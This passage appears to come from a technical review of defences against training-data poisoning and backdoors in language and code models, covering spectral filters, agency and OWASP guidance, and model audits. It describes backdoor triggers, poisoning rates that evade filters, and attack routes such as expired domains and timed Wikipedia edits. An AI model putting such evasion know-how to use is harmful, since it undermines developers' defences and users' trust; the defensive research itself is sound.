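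The guarantee for spectral filters is harder to meet when poison is rare. Tran and colleagues proved it for backdoored images on the condition that the clean and poisoned means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² limits the variance in any direction. For a poisoned share of one in a million, that distance is about 2,450σ. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a typical clean document lies no more than about 64σ from the mean. Poison that met the condition would be about 38 times as far out, so a simple norm filter would find it without spectral analysis.

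Poison at the ordinary distance of 64σ would add only about 0.004σ² to the variance in its own direction, an increase that differences of topic, language and format would easily hide. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the filter worked on images at about half the required distance, but even half of 2,450σ is far beyond any normal document.

The required distance is smaller for smaller collections. With 250 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, it is about 49σ. If all 250 came from one website with 10,000 pages, and the defender filtered that site separately, it would be about 15σ. Recording where each document came from can therefore make a statistical filter more useful, although an attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many sites.

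### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Researchers have tested spectral filters more thoroughly on models that work with code, though with much larger shares of poisoned data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) used models that write a one-sentence summary of a Python function. The backdoor made the model write the same reassuring summary for any function containing the trigger.

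The triggers left the code's behaviour unchanged. A fixed trigger is the same in every function, a grammatical trigger varies at random, and an adaptive trigger depends on the surrounding code. The attacker poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time for all nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate.

The usual filter for code scores each example by its projections on the ten directions of greatest variance, whereas the original version for images used only one. Le and colleagues tested 28 versions of the filter, varying the number of directions from 1 to 50, the model used to compute the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data discarded (10% or 15%). The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after filtering and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones.

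| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

Better settings for spectral signatures reduced the attack's success in five of the nine cases, sometimes sharply. They changed the quality of ordinary summaries by at most about one point on a 100-point scale. Some earlier reports that spectral signatures fail on code may therefore partly reflect poor settings.

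The filter did well at 1% poison, although a smaller amount of poison adds less variance and should be harder to find. However, the defender discarded at least ten times as many examples as the attacker had planted, so at least nine in ten of the discarded examples were clean. Even with this margin for error, the results depended heavily on the number of directions the filter used. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used one to three directions, and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. The poison's direction was presumably present but ranked below natural differences between functions. If only one example in a million were poisoned, that direction might not appear among the leading ones at all.

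When 5% or 10% of the data was poisoned, using fewer directions worked slightly better on average, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's against adaptive ones. Le and colleagues conclude that no single setting works against every attack. They found the best settings by retraining the model after each version of the filter and testing it with the trigger, which a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't do.

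They also found that the share of poison caught poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. If a filter catches 90% of the poison in a dataset that was 10% poisoned, the remaining data is still about 1% poisoned, and 1% was enough for every attack in the study to succeed. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the outcome much better. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the share of poison caught.

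A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fits this explanation. With 1% grammatical poison, the filter removed roughly 96% of the poison and left the data 99.957% clean. The backdoor still worked every time with the usual settings and half of the time with 50 directions. With the fixed trigger, it worked every time under both. As in Souly's experiments, a small remnant of the poison seems to be enough to implant the backdoor, although the reported success rates are all 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100%, which suggests very few test cases.

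Tuning cannot make every data filter effective. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poisoned fine-tuning data that survived eleven data-level defences, including four outlier or clustering methods on embeddings.

### What official guidance pairs with anomaly detection

US, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies still recommend looking for outliers, as one measure among many. In joint guidance, they advise developers to run anomaly detection before training and remove suspicious data points (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025). They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now.

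Most of the agencies' advice concerns provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. They say an attacker can spend as little as $60 to buy expired web domains and replace the pictures that an image dataset links to. They advise the dataset's curator to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the data can then discard files that don't match their hashes.

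A hash check detects a replaced image even if the image looks ordinary, which no outlier filter can do. But it only shows that the file has not changed since the curator computed the hash, so it misses any poison planted before then.

Wikipedia publishes copies of its text on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit pages just before they are copied and get the changes into the dataset before anyone reverts them. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

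Raw web crawls have no curator and no original version to compare them with. For these, the agencies suggest accepting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also exclude most original writing, which usually appears in one place. The agencies also advise organizations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now.

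Later results cast doubt on some of the advice. The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison if there are few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that 20 times as much clean data made no clear difference in their pretraining tests. The agencies also suggest treating a sudden change in the data or in a model's outputs as a sign of an attack, and a slow change as ordinary drift. But adding 250 documents to a billion would cause no visible change in the data, whether sudden or slow.

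OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security checklists, gives similar advice. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) lists anomaly detection alongside records of data origins, checks on data vendors, version control for datasets, and adversarial testing of the model. It also suggests watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, though a few hundred poisoned documents would hardly affect an average over billions of tokens. For AI agents, OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends monitoring for statistical anomalies, along with a documented chain of custody and adversarial tests before release. OWASP ranked data and model poisoning fourth among the top ten risks for language-model applications in 2025, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks fifth in the 2026 list.

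In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST warns that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. It cites tests in which spectral signatures and a clustering method failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December.

Recent academic surveys also treat data filtering as only one stage of defence. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide defences against poisoning into removing suspicious examples before training, limiting their effect during training, and detecting or repairing poisoned models afterwards. Their two examples of removal before training are filters from 2018, by Tran's and Paudice's teams. They add that defenders of models that combine text with images or sound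 can't assume which kind of input the attacker has altered. Signals that look harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, so a filter that scores text and images separately could miss them.

### Auditing the trained model

A developer who can't find the poison in the training data may still be able to detect its effects in the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that does this for models that complete computer code. In the paper's tests, the attacker wants the model to suggest insecure code. The auditor can send prompts and read the answers, but can't see the training data or the model's weights and doesn't know the trigger.

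The tool, CodeScan, works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a type of security flaw and collects harmless prompts for tasks in which that flaw could occur.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of all the prompts, lets the model complete them, and repeats this for each token in a vocabulary.
3. It looks for code structures that recur across the completions, ignoring superficial differences such as variable names.
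4. A language model checks whether a recurring structure contains the flaw. If so, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

An earlier tool, BAIT, looked only for completions that repeat almost word for word. On code this produced many false alarms, because clean models also repeat themselves. Given the start of a list of months, for example, almost any model will finish it the same way. BAIT also missed many real attacks. Even when given the first token of the insecure code, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

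CodeScan avoids many of these false alarms by checking what the recurring code does. In tests on 117 models, it distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97% accuracy. But the auditor has to name the flaws in advance, so an attacker who chose a different flaw would escape detection. The tests covered only three flaws.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with audits of both the whole dataset and the trained model, although the model audits in their tests identified an attack only some of the time.

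Audits after training have an advantage in timing because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can study both the data and the model afterwards. A developer can therefore check an old dataset with a method that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poison. NIST also describes a technique called poison forensics, which can trace an attack discovered after release back to the training examples responsible. The developer can then remove those examples and, if the provenance records are good enough, look for others from the same source.
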